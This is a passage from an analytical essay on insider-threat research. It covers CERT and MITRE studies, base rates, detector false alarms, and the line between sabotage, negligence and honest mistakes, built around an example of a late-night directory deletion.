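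In describing their model, Moore and colleagues also write that findings from such case comparisons "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to a wider set of cases. Sabotage is also rare, so it is hard to study by following a group of employees and waiting for some of them to attack. They based their suggested countermeasures on expert opinion because the case files rarely had data on what worked. They checked their seven observations against data from the same study that had supplied the cases, so the check can confirm that the observations describe those cases but not that they would hold for new ones.

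In *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (2006), Band, Cappelli and colleagues presented an earlier version of the model, which they called descriptive. They needed more data to make it predictive, and asked for better information on which technical actions do and do not indicate sabotage and on how common the risk factors are compared with actual attacks.

The study's biggest limitation for telling malice from carelessness is that it included only insiders who had intentionally misused their access. It had no cases of people who destroyed data through negligence, by mistake or because an outsider had deceived them. The researchers could count how often saboteurs showed a given sign, but they couldn't compare that with how often careless insiders showed it.

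A sign helps to separate two groups only if it is more common in one than in the other. The study found that 80% of saboteurs had drawn concern beforehand. If 40% of people who destroy data by accident had also drawn concern, finding this sign would double the odds of sabotage. If the figure for accidents were also 80%, the sign would be useless, and at 90% it would point slightly toward an accident. The study doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth. Since the concerning conduct includes absence and poor work, a high figure among careless employees wouldn't be surprising.

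Comparing saboteurs with ordinary employees would fill only part of this gap. It would help show whether the signs predict an attack, which matters to a company deciding whom to monitor. But the loss in the 23:40 deletion has already happened, so its investigator needs to know how saboteurs differ from people who caused similar losses by accident.

Some of the evidence is persuasive even without a comparison group. It is hard to see why a careless person would write to a relative about wanting to harm the company, or rehearse a deletion and then disguise it. These acts are evidence of intent because they show what the person knew and wanted, however common they are among saboteurs. General signs such as conflict or lateness have no such direct connection to the act, so they are much harder to interpret without a comparison group.

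CISA's latest guide is still meant to teach employees about behavioral indicators of risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

### From a case collection to a data standard

CERT kept adding cases. Moore and colleagues had a library of more than 250 in 2008. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012), drew on more than 700, and by the seventh edition in 2021 there were more than 3,000. The guide turns the research into recommended practices. Gardner and colleagues trace a change in its aim through its title, which went from the "prevention and detection" of insider threats in 2005 to "managing insider risk" in 2021.

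The rules for including a case also became stricter after the 2005 study. CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, written when the collection had passed 700 cases, states that a US court had found every insider guilty. The stricter rule gives more assurance that the insiders were malicious, but it excludes doubtful cases like that of the city employee who resigned.

By 2021, CERT's definition of insider threat covered unintentional harm, and unintentional incidents were among the main types in the collection. Gardner and colleagues place each case on a malicious or an unintentional "motivation scale." But the collection held only cases the insider had lost in court, and few careless employees end up in court. An engineer who deletes the wrong directory, reports it at once and helps to restore the data is unlikely to appear in the collection. The careless insiders who do appear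 may be unusually reckless, or may have caused unusually expensive damage, so they are a poor comparison group for everyday accidents.

A larger and more varied collection of cases would help, and CERT has tried to make one possible by giving organizations a common format, the Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard (IIDES). The Software Engineering Institute (2025) presented it in a podcast in March 2025. GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection* describes the standard as a way to help practitioners build, maintain, anonymize and share case data. If companies shared the incidents they now handle privately, researchers could compare sabotage with ordinary mistakes, provided that the records reliably distinguished the two.

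IIDES records intent mainly through the type of incident. The Software Engineering Institute's *incident-type-vocab* lists fraud, sabotage, espionage, violence and unintentional incidents. Sabotage means deliberate actions to harm an organization's infrastructure, such as deleting code or, as on CISA's list, not complying with IT procedures. In an unintentional incident, the insider "unwittingly causes harm" or makes serious harm much more likely, without malicious intent. The institute's *incident-subtype-vocab* divides unintentional incidents into negligence and accidents, much as CISA does.

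Someone recording the 23:40 deletion would therefore have to decide why it happened before choosing a type. If the administrator wanted to hurt the company, it is sabotage. If he knowingly skipped checking with the directory's owner but meant no harm, it is negligence. If he typed the command in the wrong window, it is an accident. There is no subtype for an administrator who was deceived, so his case would probably be recorded as an accident too, and anyone who looked only at the category would miss the outsider's role.

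The Software Engineering Institute's *PYIIDES package*, a Python version of the standard, has fields for the insider's motives, stressful events, past concerning behavior, court pleas and verdicts. Each action can have a date and a place in a sequence, so an investigator can preserve the order of events even when some times are missing. Another field records whether anyone observed the action when it happened, which would help researchers separate warnings a company ignored from those it found only after the damage.

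But the record has no separate field for intent, or for how confident the investigator is in the chosen type. The person entering the case can select more than one type, but selecting both sabotage and unintentional could mean either that the case involved both or that the investigator couldn't decide between them. By contrast, the record must specify whether a figure for financial or other losses is an estimate.

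A guilty plea or a verdict gives later readers some independent support for the label "sabotage." Many of the cases researchers most need will have neither, because the employer dealt with them privately. For those, the free-text comments may be a researcher's only way to tell a well-supported finding of sabotage from a guess.

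## Do malicious insiders behave differently from honest ones?

In the Secret Service and CERT study, 80% of the saboteurs had worried someone before they attacked. A company watching its staff can't tell from that figure alone how likely a worrying employee is to be a saboteur. That likelihood depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of all employees who are saboteurs.

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, five of them saboteurs, and watches for a sign that 80% of saboteurs show. Suppose also that 5% of everyone else shows it, which is an assumption because the study included no honest employees. The company would flag four saboteurs and about 500 innocent people, so only about 0.8% of those flagged would be saboteurs.

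The sign is 16 times as common among saboteurs as among other staff, so seeing it raises the chance that an employee is a saboteur from 0.05% to 0.8%. But for half of the flagged employees to be saboteurs, only four of the 9,995 honest employees, or about 0.04%, could show the sign, and arguing with coworkers and arriving late are far more common than that.

Combining signs helps, but less than it would if the signs were independent. If the company required a second, independent sign with the same two percentages, it would flag about 25 innocent people and three saboteurs. About 11% of the flagged people would be saboteurs, but the company would miss nearly two of the five. In practice, the signs tend to occur together. An employee who quarrels with a manager is also more likely to get a poor review, so the review adds little evidence beyond the quarrel.

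An investigator looking into a known loss starts with far fewer suspects, so the same sign can count for more there.

### The critical path

Many security staff organize warning signs with the critical path model, developed mainly by the psychologist Eric Shaw. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence to work out how a troubled employee becomes dangerous.

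The path has four elements. People bring personal predispositions to the job, such as a psychiatric condition that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Stressors such as a death in the family, debt or a bad review then put pressure on them. Next, they behave in concerning ways that colleagues can see. Finally, the organization responds badly, by ignoring the problem or by acting so abruptly that it makes it worse. In one of the cases, a company fired its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications, and several years later he hacked the company. After his capture, he said that security staff had humiliated him while firing him. He had an obvious reason to blame them, but his account fits CERT's observation that sanctions can deepen a grievance.

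Shaw and Sellers argue that risk grows as the factors accumulate, roughly in the order given, and that very few employees show all of them. Even those few may never do harm, because good management or a change in circumstances can take a person off the path. Shaw and Sellers don't claim that a single sign makes someone a suspect.

Most of the evidence for the model comes from known offenders. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite a finding that 92% of insiders who gave protected information to a foreign government had first experienced at least one negative event at work. A stressful work environment counts as such an event, so the figure for honest employees could also be high.

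MITRE uses "characteristic" for a pattern that known offenders share, and "indicator" only for one that also distinguishes them from the rest of the workforce. By that standard, heavy drinking and narcissism are only characteristics.

The model's developers have started on the missing comparison with a pilot study. The average risk score was 14.8 for people they knew to be in good standing, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. However, the offenders' scores came from archived cases, so closer scrutiny may explain some of the gap. The developers called these results preliminary and accept that the model still needs full validation.

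The pilot also had no group of people who had caused damage by accident. Dupuis and Khadeer (2016), in *Curiosity Killed the Organization*, came closer to comparing malicious and non-malicious insiders, with a survey designed to measure both. They found the two groups' psychological profiles very similar in many respects. A tendency toward negative emotions was strongly associated with insider-threat behavior. The result is only suggestive, because people may not admit to malice in a survey, but it gives investigators little reason to think a personality profile could distinguish a saboteur from a careless colleague.

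Some psychologists reject the idea that insiders follow a single path to harming an organization. They argue that ordinary social pressures can lead people to do so in several ways, in reply to Shaw and Sellers, who write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Most people who break security rules are taking shortcuts and mean no harm. Others have divided loyalties. Among those who act deliberately, some want money, some want revenge, and some believe they are helping people outside the organization. A model built around personal trouble and grievance may describe a vengeful administrator well but not someone who leaks documents on principle.

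The model's developers accept that offenders differ and that a growing grievance drives only some of them. Shaw and Sellers wanted to help security staff assess employees who had already come to their attention and decide which cases to examine first. They described the ability to predict who will do harm as "not well established." In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* (2024), Shaw called the model a useful heuristic and wrote that its developers had never considered it the definitive approach.

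This is a reasonable defense if the aim is to help people. A company that offers 504 stressed employees counseling or a better manager does little harm to the 500 who were never a danger. If it searches their email instead, the false alarms matter much more.

MITRE objects that nobody has validated the critical path for prediction, and that organizations cannot use it to detect malicious insiders or generate risk scores. MITRE and Shaw are close on prediction but disagree about scores. Shaw describes two scoring tools, one that takes about two hours per case and one that takes about 20 minutes. The longer one compares the person with known offenders. Shaw reports that different raters using it reach similar scores, and that the two tools' scores agree closely. This agreement makes the scoring consistent, but it doesn't show that people with high scores go on to attack.

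Shaw has also added categories over time, including stressors that affect a whole community, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. These may help a manager understand why staff are struggling, but they can't help identify a saboteur because they affect honest staff too.

Shaw and MITRE also differ on analyzing language. Shaw describes software that searches employees' messages for anger, blame and a sense of victimization to find people at risk. MITRE considers such analysis unproven for finding insiders in advance because it flags too much irrelevant material, but thinks it can provide evidence of intent once something else has identified a risk. That distinction makes sense because a threatening email is much stronger evidence after a loss it could explain.

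### Same task, different intentions

An experiment can show how honest people would behave in an offender's place, which case files can't. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) reports that MITRE had spent three years developing Elicit, a prototype to help analysts find insiders who misused legitimate access to steal information. That work prompted engineers and social scientists to compare malicious users directly with a benign group.

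Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, recruited 61 MITRE employees, including administrative, technical and managerial staff, and told them they were testing software against keystroke logging. This cover story let participants consent to monitoring without learning its purpose. Telling the control group not to behave maliciously would have revealed that purpose. The proctor who worked with participants didn't know the hypotheses either.

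The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two roles. In both, the participant had money problems and had to search for information. In the malicious role, the participant had accepted a better-paid job that required bringing inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, the participant was researching a topic for a high-profile team, and excellent work would earn a promotion and a raise. Everyone had ten hours over seven days, used a monitored laptop and handed in the findings on a CD.

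The malicious group tended to run more searches, download as many relevant documents as possible and keep them whole. The benign group gathered less and was significantly more likely to combine and organize what it found. Malicious participants handed in an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for benign participants. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and more often reached information indirectly, which the researchers took as attempts to avoid monitoring. The benign group showed no significant signs of evasion.

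This is better evidence than a collection of convictions, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much in personality or habits beforehand. But the size of the difference is uncertain. Caputo and colleagues didn't report how many of the 61 people were in each role, and they excluded a few who had guessed the study's purpose or not completed it properly. They also gave no measure of spread for either average, so a few people who copied very large files could account for much of the gap.

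The malicious pattern, which the researchers call "grab and go", may also partly reflect what the participants needed to produce, not just their intent. Someone bringing documents to a new employer has little reason to summarize them, while someone hoping to impress a research team has a reason to. An honest employee collecting every document on a contract for an audit might look much like the malicious group.

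Participants used a separate laptop because they would not allow monitoring software on their own machines, so the researchers couldn't see how the task mixed with ordinary work and personal activity. They also had to filter out events the computer generated by itself, such as automatic saves, before they could study what people had done.

MITRE's later experiments addressed some of these problems by using a live corporate network. In 2018, 150 employees working on the premises searched for and collected sensitive information without removing it. In 2021, another 150, all working remotely because of the pandemic, also sent the information out of the network. *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (MITRE, 2024) describes three groups in the 2021 experiment. The benign group sent the information out as part of its everyday work for a government customer. The malicious group had a nearly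 identical scenario but sent the information to a competitor. The "super malicious" group had the same scenario as the malicious group, but its members were experts in attacking and defending computer systems.

Fifty of the participants had that specialist expertise, according to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators*. MITRE hasn't published how the others were divided between the two remaining groups. Comparing those two groups is the best test of the effect of intent, because the experts differed from the benign group in both intent and skill, and there was no benign group of experts to show how much skill mattered.

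The researchers recorded activity during the week of the task, the week before and the week after. They collected more than 10 terabytes of data on files, email, messages, web browsing, printing and other activity. They also interviewed participants about their decisions, so they could compare what someone had been trying to do with the activity recorded.

MITRE found that malicious participants searched for and collected information differently from benign participants doing the same task. *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes the resulting indicators as statistically significant. (UAM is user activity monitoring, software that records what people do on a computer.) Most of the useful indicators were visible only in data from the computer itself, not in network traffic.

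But a statistically significant difference between groups can still be too small to classify individuals. Judging that requires knowing how often each group showed an indicator. MITRE shares the indicators with organizations' insider-risk managers but doesn't publish those rates. According to MITRE's *Media & Publications* page, the team keeps most of its research unpublished because of its sponsors' sensitivities and to avoid helping adversaries. The second reason is understandable, but without the rates, outsiders can't use these experiments to work out how many honest employees an indicator would flag.

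The null results have been published more fully. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports three analyses from 2023. One combined the 2018 and 2021 experiments, covering 8,626 different computer activities, and found that most indicators worked for both remote and on-site staff.

Another analysis tested whether the order of activities mattered. The researchers generated 5,957,005 sequences from 8,000 activities they had previously identified as possible indicators. Only 13 sequences looked potentially useful for identifying malicious participants. With so many candidates, a few could look useful by chance, so the 13 would need testing on new people. MITRE recommends looking for combinations of risky activities without worrying about their exact order. This advice applies to searching a whole workforce for unknown insiders. When investigators reconstruct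 a single incident, it still matters whether someone made a copy before or after deleting the original.

The remaining analysis examined how people removed data and tried to avoid suspicion. Many of the methods broke no rule. Many left traces in the logs, but the researchers found it hard to tell malicious use from legitimate use. Other employees used some of the same methods every day for ordinary work, such as sending documents to customers. MITRE also advises organizations not to treat work outside normal hours as a sign of risk unless it is egregious.

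The participants were all employees playing a role with their employer's permission. They didn't risk prison and had no real grievance, and those in the 2021 study knew they were supposed to avoid getting caught. People who have been growing angry for months may behave differently. All the tasks also involved taking information, whereas a saboteur who already knows which directory to delete doesn't need to search. The experiments support the claim that intent can change how people collect information, but they didn't test whether it changes how people delete it.

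### What automated detectors find

Companies can't examine every employee's logs by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the search. They need records in which someone has already marked the malicious activity, but companies rarely share these because they contain private messages and trade secrets. Glasser and Lindauer, in *Bridging the Gap* (2013), called the difficulty of getting suitable data a significant hindrance and proposed synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real activity. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, instead inserted fictional malicious activity into records of real users.

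The CERT dataset, a product of the synthetic approach, is now the standard test. Release 4.2, a widely used version, simulates logins, file use, email, web browsing and connected devices for about 1,000 employees over 17 months. Seventy of the employees, or 7%, are malicious insiders following scripts. That is 140 times the share in the invented company with five saboteurs among 10,000 staff. The dataset's *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* warn that it contains "an unrealistically high amount" of malicious activity.

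*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, lists further limitations. The CERT data contain no patterns of social engineering (deceiving people into doing something harmful), and they predate much of what investigators would now read, such as workplace chat threads and tickets. A detector trained on these data therefore has no examples of deceived insiders to learn from. A high score also can't show that the detector distinguishes sabotage from an accident, because the test only requires separating scripted malicious incidents from simulated background activity.

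One of the better recent results also illustrates the base-rate problem. On release 4.2, the system in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) found 81.4% of the insiders, and 57.6% of the people it flagged were insiders. Those percentages correspond to 57 of the 70 insiders and 42 innocent employees. (The paper calls the dataset real, but CERT's data are simulated.)

If the system had the same error rates in the company of 10,000, it would flag about 450 innocent people and four of the five saboteurs. The share of flagged people who were saboteurs would fall from 57.6% to about 0.9%. The warning sign in the first example gave almost the same result.

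Some common measures don't show how many false alarms a system will raise. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that earlier studies often relied on recall, the share of malicious cases that a system finds, or on ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a malicious example higher than an innocent one. Neither measure changes when innocent examples become a thousand times more common, but an analyst then has many more false alarms to read.

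Researchers also select different parts of the data. The test group in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) had 70 insiders and 79 other users. That may be a sensible way to study a model's explanations, but insiders make up far less than half of a real workplace. The same paper counts five insiders in release 6.2, while *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) describes using all 29. The 2025 paper trained its system on 172,970 stretches of normal activity and 339 malicious ones. Because the papers use such different data, a higher score in one doesn't establish that its method is better.

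*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows the burden of false alarms more clearly by counting them per day. On release 4.2, a method that compared each user or device with its own past behavior found 89% of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day, almost one for every three employees. Methods that combined several signals reduced this to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but they found only about half of the insiders. Another method found all the insiders and raised 12,000 false alarms a day.

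The same paper then tested the methods on real login records, 1.05 billion events from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included a team imitating attackers. None of the standard methods found any of the 169 attack cases while staying under 100 false alarms a day. With an additional signal, one method raised one correct alert, which covered 19 of the cases. Login records contain much less information than CERT's simulated files and emails, so the change from synthetic to real data may not be the only reason the methods did poorly.

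*Insider-threat detection* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of an anomaly detector at three multinational companies. The detector learned each user's normal behavior and raised an alert when someone departed from it. At the first company it raised 24,951 alerts in 70 days, about 356 a day, and flagged 3,284 of the 4,330 employees at least once. The researchers thought about 300 a day reasonable for an organization with more than 20,000 employees. They had deliberately included more kinds of alert than a company would normally use, but the real data also produced more extreme departures from normal than their synthetic data had.

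Some of the most striking alerts had innocent explanations. One employee had decrypted more than 35,000 files, which surprised the company's analysts and worried them because they hadn't noticed. They found that the employee had been copying non-sensitive files to other hard drives for legitimate purposes. Another employee set off 54 alerts in two days involving email, files and devices, a pattern that looked like data theft. The analysts classed these alerts as false positives, although they couldn't establish why the account had been inactive for so long beforehand.

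The second company offered a fairer test because its security staff had acted out eight insider attacks while appearing to work normally. The detector found one, carried out by the only user with more than two high-severity alerts in a single day, so unusual activity can sometimes lead to the right person. The other seven attacks were either missing from the data or fell within the period the system used to learn what was normal. Real sabotage could also go undetected if an employee was already misusing access when monitoring began, because the system would learn to treat that misuse as normal.

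At the third company, privacy concerns prevented analysts from giving feedback on the alerts. The researchers couldn't even confirm that activity the system marked as outside office hours took place outside them, because the logs might have used the time zone of a server in another country.

MITRE concluded from its 2021 experiment that anomaly detection was not helpful for finding insiders. It may be more useful for finding compromised accounts, because in MITRE's monitoring data, intruders using someone else's account behave differently from real employees.

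An anomaly detector compares an account's activity with its past activity or that of similar accounts. It would give the 23:40 deletion the same score whether the administrator wanted revenge, typed in the wrong window or believed a caller posing as the head of the department. If he cleared out old directories most nights, the detector might not flag this deletion even if it was sabotage.

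## How carelessness became a category of its own

CERT studied insiders for more than a decade before it defined the careless ones. In the fourth edition of its guide, from December 2012, CERT named accidental insiders as a distinct pattern but dealt only with theft, sabotage and fraud, according to a passage that Open Measure reproduces. CERT's first study of what it called the unintentional insider threat followed in 2013.

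*Unintentional Insider Threat* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014) presented the study's initial findings and cited a survey in which more than 40% of security professionals named accidental leaks and similar employee errors as their greatest concern. Researchers had largely overlooked such errors, and the team wanted to direct research funding toward them. The sabotage studies had no set of careless insiders for investigators to compare with the malicious ones, and the new category could provide one.

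### The definition and its test of intent

CERT's definition has four parts. The first two are that the person works or once worked for the organization, or with it as a contractor or business partner, and that it has at some point given them permission to use its network, systems or data. They exclude a thief who steals a password but include the employee who gave it away. CERT's researchers didn't always follow these requirements. Their later collection of deception cases includes bank customers who fell for fake emails, although they acknowledged that customers aren't necessarily insiders.

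The third part is that the person acts, or fails to act, "without malicious intent." Failing to act could include never installing a security update. The fourth is that the person harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information, or substantially raises the probability of serious harm to them later. A lost laptop can therefore count even if nobody reads what is on it. Deleting a department's files counts because it makes them unavailable.

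The third part decides the hard cases. Greitzer and colleagues give the example of a guard who fails to check every badge and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The guard knowingly broke a rule but didn't mean to cause harm, so he is an unintentional insider. By the same test, the administrator who deleted the directory at 23:40 without asking its owner belongs in the same category as the one who typed the command in the wrong window. An investigator who proves that the administrator knew the rule has ruled out one kind of honest mistake but hasn't shown malice.

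This test suits sabotage better than theft. An employee who copies a customer list to get a better job may not want to hurt the old employer. The paper from January 2014 states that malicious intent "requires" the intention to cause harm. Read literally, that would make this thief an unintentional insider. Two later papers by CERT researchers that year changed the verb to "includes," which allows other motives, such as gain, but doesn't specify them.

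The word "unwittingly," which wasn't in the 2013 wording, creates another difficulty. The CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) explains that researchers added it to the fourth part after studying deceived insiders, to emphasize that these people largely don't know or understand the effect of their actions. The word accurately describes an employee who types a password into a fake login page. It fits the guard less well, yet Greitzer and colleagues give him as an example directly after the revised definition.

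The two can be reconciled by reading the guard as breaking the rule wittingly but causing the harm unwittingly, since he knows that he is skipping a check but not that he is letting in an arsonist. But this reading leaves out anyone who foresees the harm. Suppose the administrator suspected that the directory held the department's only current files, and deleted it anyway because he wanted to go home. He was reckless, because he knew of a serious risk of harm and went ahead without wanting the harm. He had no malicious intent but didn't act unwittingly either, so the revised wording doesn't cover him, although the 2013 wording did.

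CERT has been inconsistent about including the word "unwittingly". The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), leaves it out, while the IIDES data standard includes it. The guide also defines a malicious insider as someone who intentionally used access in a way that harmed the organization, whether or not they intended the harm. Taken literally, both of the guide's definitions cover the reckless administrator. Two careful analysts could therefore classify the same deletion in opposite ways, and anyone who later counted the cases would not know about the inconsistency.

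### The first 35 incidents

Greitzer and colleagues found only 35 incidents with enough information to analyze and called their results preliminary. They sorted the incidents by how the information got out.

| Type of incident | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure | 49% | Posting sensitive information online or sending it to the wrong person |
| Lost equipment | 28% | Losing, discarding or having someone steal a laptop, phone or storage device |
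| Outsider entry by deception | 17% | Letting in malicious software through a fake email or a planted USB drive |
| Paper records | 6% | Losing, discarding or having someone steal documents |

None of these types indicates what the employee knew. Someone who loses a laptop may have taken it home against the rules, or may have followed every rule and had it stolen in a burglary. The types also leave out accidental deletion. The definition covers lost availability, so the GitLab engineer who removed the wrong directory would qualify, but his case would fit none of the four types. CERT was still using essentially the same types in 2020. An investigator with a missing directory would therefore find few, if any, careless insiders in the new collection who had done what the suspect did.

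The collection had grown to 110 cases by July 2014, and 44 of them, or 40%, involved phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) or a similar deception. CERT had spent the intervening time looking for deception cases and had widened the category to include stolen passwords, so the rise from the earlier 17% doesn't show that deception had more than doubled. The CERT Insider Threat Team also warned that organizations are reluctant to report unintentional incidents and that reports usually lack the detail needed to work out why the incidents happened.

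The team's remedy was a confidential database where organizations would report their own incidents, including near misses, as many hospitals and manufacturers do. A conference version of *Unintentional Insider Threats* illustrates the idea with an employee at a large company who works late on a quarterly forecast and means to email the spreadsheet to her boss, but sends it to a journalist at the industry's largest trade magazine. In the morning she finds the journalist's reply thanking her for the data, and she reports the mistake at once. Her company has learned that nothing stops a tired employee from emailing its entire forecast to an outsider, and a malicious employee could use the same route.

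### Tired, rushed and deceived

Greitzer and colleagues drew most of their list of causes from research on human performance. Time pressure makes even well-trained people perform worse, and long stretches of heavy work cause fatigue. Stress narrows attention, so people notice fewer cues. Employees with a lot of email are more likely to respond to phishing. Security systems are often hard for ordinary users to understand, and people avoid systems they find difficult.

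One of these findings makes negligence harder to tell apart from honest mistakes. People who feel overloaded tend to accept a lower standard of work and drop some security steps, even critical ones. An administrator who skips a check at the end of a fourteen-hour day may know the rule well without having made much of a decision to break it.

Evidence from actual cases of deceived insiders is limited. Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (2014), collected 28 cases, 25 of them from news articles. They identified fatigue in at least one, where the victim answered a phishing message late at night without examining it properly. They suggested that journalists may be easier to deceive because their employers value speed. They cautioned that case studies can't support general conclusions, and the CERT Insider Threat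 Team asked readers to take "contributing factor" to mean "potential contributing factor".

The cases show that falling for a deception isn't always careless. In one government organization, all the targets had been trained after an earlier attack, but a realistic email about staff benefits still fooled about five of them. In several studies, between 3% and 11% of people responded to test phishing emails, but in an experiment with 487 Indiana University students, 72% did. Greitzer and colleagues speculated that the attack in that experiment was more sophisticated. If so, whether someone clicks may depend more on the quality of the message than on the person who receives it.

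Attackers also use each deception to make the next one easier. At an online publication, hackers tricked some employees, took over their email accounts, and used them to pose as colleagues when writing to other staff. An employee targeted later in such an attack sees a message from a coworker's real address. An investigator who starts with that employee could easily blame them for an attack that began with someone else.

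Knowing that a suspect was tired or overloaded makes an innocent explanation more plausible, but it doesn't rule out sabotage, because Moore and colleagues listed stressful events among the conditions that also make sabotage more likely. Personality is no more useful, since the two 2014 papers disagree on whether openness is linked to being harder or easier to deceive.

### From "insider threat" to "insider risk"

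Other organizations were unhappy with definitions that covered only malice. In November 2015, a subcommittee of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US industry and government group, complained that most existing definitions left out some aspect of the problem. INSA (2015) reported that several industries found the definitions hindered their insider threat programs.

In March 2017, CERT combined the two kinds of insider by defining insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorized access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally," in a way that could harm the organization. Robb reports in *Insider Threats* that CERT wanted a concise definition that would cover both physical and computer harm and work for both government and industry. Unlike the older definitions, which described a person, the new one describes a possibility, so a company can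 have an insider threat before anyone has done anything.

The security training organization SANS objects to definitions this broad. Its *Decoding Insider Threat* lists nine scenarios, including an employee who falls for a phishing email and an attacker who enters a website through a flaw a developer left by accident. SANS argues that if all nine count as insider threats, the term covers practically every risk an organization has and loses its value. The objection is strongest for investigators, because the 2017 definition includes every version of the 23:40 deletion in which the administrator was at the keyboard.

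The broad definition makes more sense for prevention. A rule that two people must approve the deletion of a backup protects equally against a vengeful administrator and a tired one, so the company doesn't need to predict which it will face. In *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, Theis (2020) described the goal of an insider program as reducing risk to critical assets to an acceptable level, where risk combines an event's likelihood with the damage it would do. Intent matters less in calculating that risk than in a disciplinary hearing.

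Theis, who worked at CERT, also listed behavioral warning signs for each type of incident. Previous rule violations appear under both sabotage and unintentional incidents. This overlap is harmless when a company is deciding whom to help or watch, but it means an investigator can't tell the two apart from a suspect's record of broken rules alone. CERT gave no figures for how common such a record is in each group.

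CISA revised its own guide on September 9, 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the revision adds case studies, statistics, and advice on remote work, visitor screening and employees who leave on bad terms. The new material on AI covers how it can be used to manipulate or deceive people, which makes deceived insiders more important. If an attacker can imitate a manager's voice on the phone, the administrator who deletes a directory on that manager's apparent orders has a better excuse than he would have had in 2013.

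According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), CISA's acting director had recently uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT. He had a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security, but to an investigator who saw only a record of the upload, he would have appeared to have broken a rule.

### The dispute over "negligent"

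Many organizations still call all unintentional insiders negligent. IBM's *What are insider threats?* applies the word to people who fall for phishing, bypass security controls to save time, lose a laptop or email a file to the wrong address. Of these people, only those who bypass the controls have necessarily broken a rule on purpose.

MITRE objects that calling all non-malicious insiders "negligent" implies intent and blame, and divides them into three types. Negligent insiders know the risk and don't care. Mistaken insiders make errors, often because security is a small part of a job with too many other tasks. Outsmarted insiders fall for an adversary's trick, sometimes one so new that no training has covered it. MITRE reports seeing companies treat all three types as negligent and therefore choose the wrong response, such as remedial training, which can discourage employees who were deceived.

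Blaming people for honest mistakes can also make concealment weaker evidence of malice, because employees who expect punishment have more reason to hide their mistakes. Concealment is more suspicious where people can report errors safely.

Greitzer and colleagues look beyond the individual more than MITRE does. They recommend examining the conditions that contributed to or "even made inevitable" the error, such as unclear procedures, too few staff or badly designed systems. If a company gives its test and live servers nearly identical names and schedules maintenance for midnight, disciplining the person who confuses them will do little to stop another tired administrator from making the same mistake.

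But working conditions can't explain everything, and a company needs a way to respond when an employee understands a rule and ignores it. The 2018 CERT guide recommends that employers document their policies and enforce them consistently, and also that they organize work to reduce stress and mistakes. Consistent enforcement also helps investigators. If everyone skips the check with the directory's owner and managers never object, investigators can learn almost nothing about one administrator from the fact that he skipped it.

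MITRE's definition of negligence has a gap, because plenty of people know a rule, care about their employer and break the rule anyway. Durenleau and Badaczewski shared a password to renew a license before a deadline. They don't fit MITRE's "do not care," but they weren't mistaken about the rule and nobody tricked them. The simpler definition of a negligent insider, as someone who knows a rule and disregards it without wanting the harm, fits them best of those used in this field because it doesn't imply that they were indifferent.

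Such people seem to be common. Posey and Shoss (2022), in *Why Employees Violate Cybersecurity Policies*, asked more than 330 remote workers to report their stress and their compliance with security rules every day for two weeks. In that time, 67% broke a rule at least once, and on average people failed to comply in one of every 20 tasks. In 85% of the cases where they knowingly broke a rule, they said they did it to do their job better, to get something they needed, or to help someone else work. They reported wanting to cause harm in only 3%. They were also more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stress.

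People have a reason not to admit malice in a survey, so the 3% figure may be too low. It also covers all rule-breaking, most of which does no damage, so it doesn't measure how often the violations behind serious losses are malicious. Still, if two-thirds of staff break a rule within two weeks, an investigator can find a violation in almost anyone's recent history.

Unapproved AI tools are now a common example. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a report from the security company Netskope in which 47% of employees used personal AI accounts at work. Their reasons included efficiency, familiarity and the lack of an approved alternative, much like those Posey and Shoss heard. But the same article cites a survey by KnowBe4, which sells security training, in which only 18.5% of employees were aware of their organization's AI policy. An employee who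 uploads a confidential file has made a mistake if they didn't know about the policy and is negligent if they had read it, but the upload log looks the same in both cases.

### How common each type is

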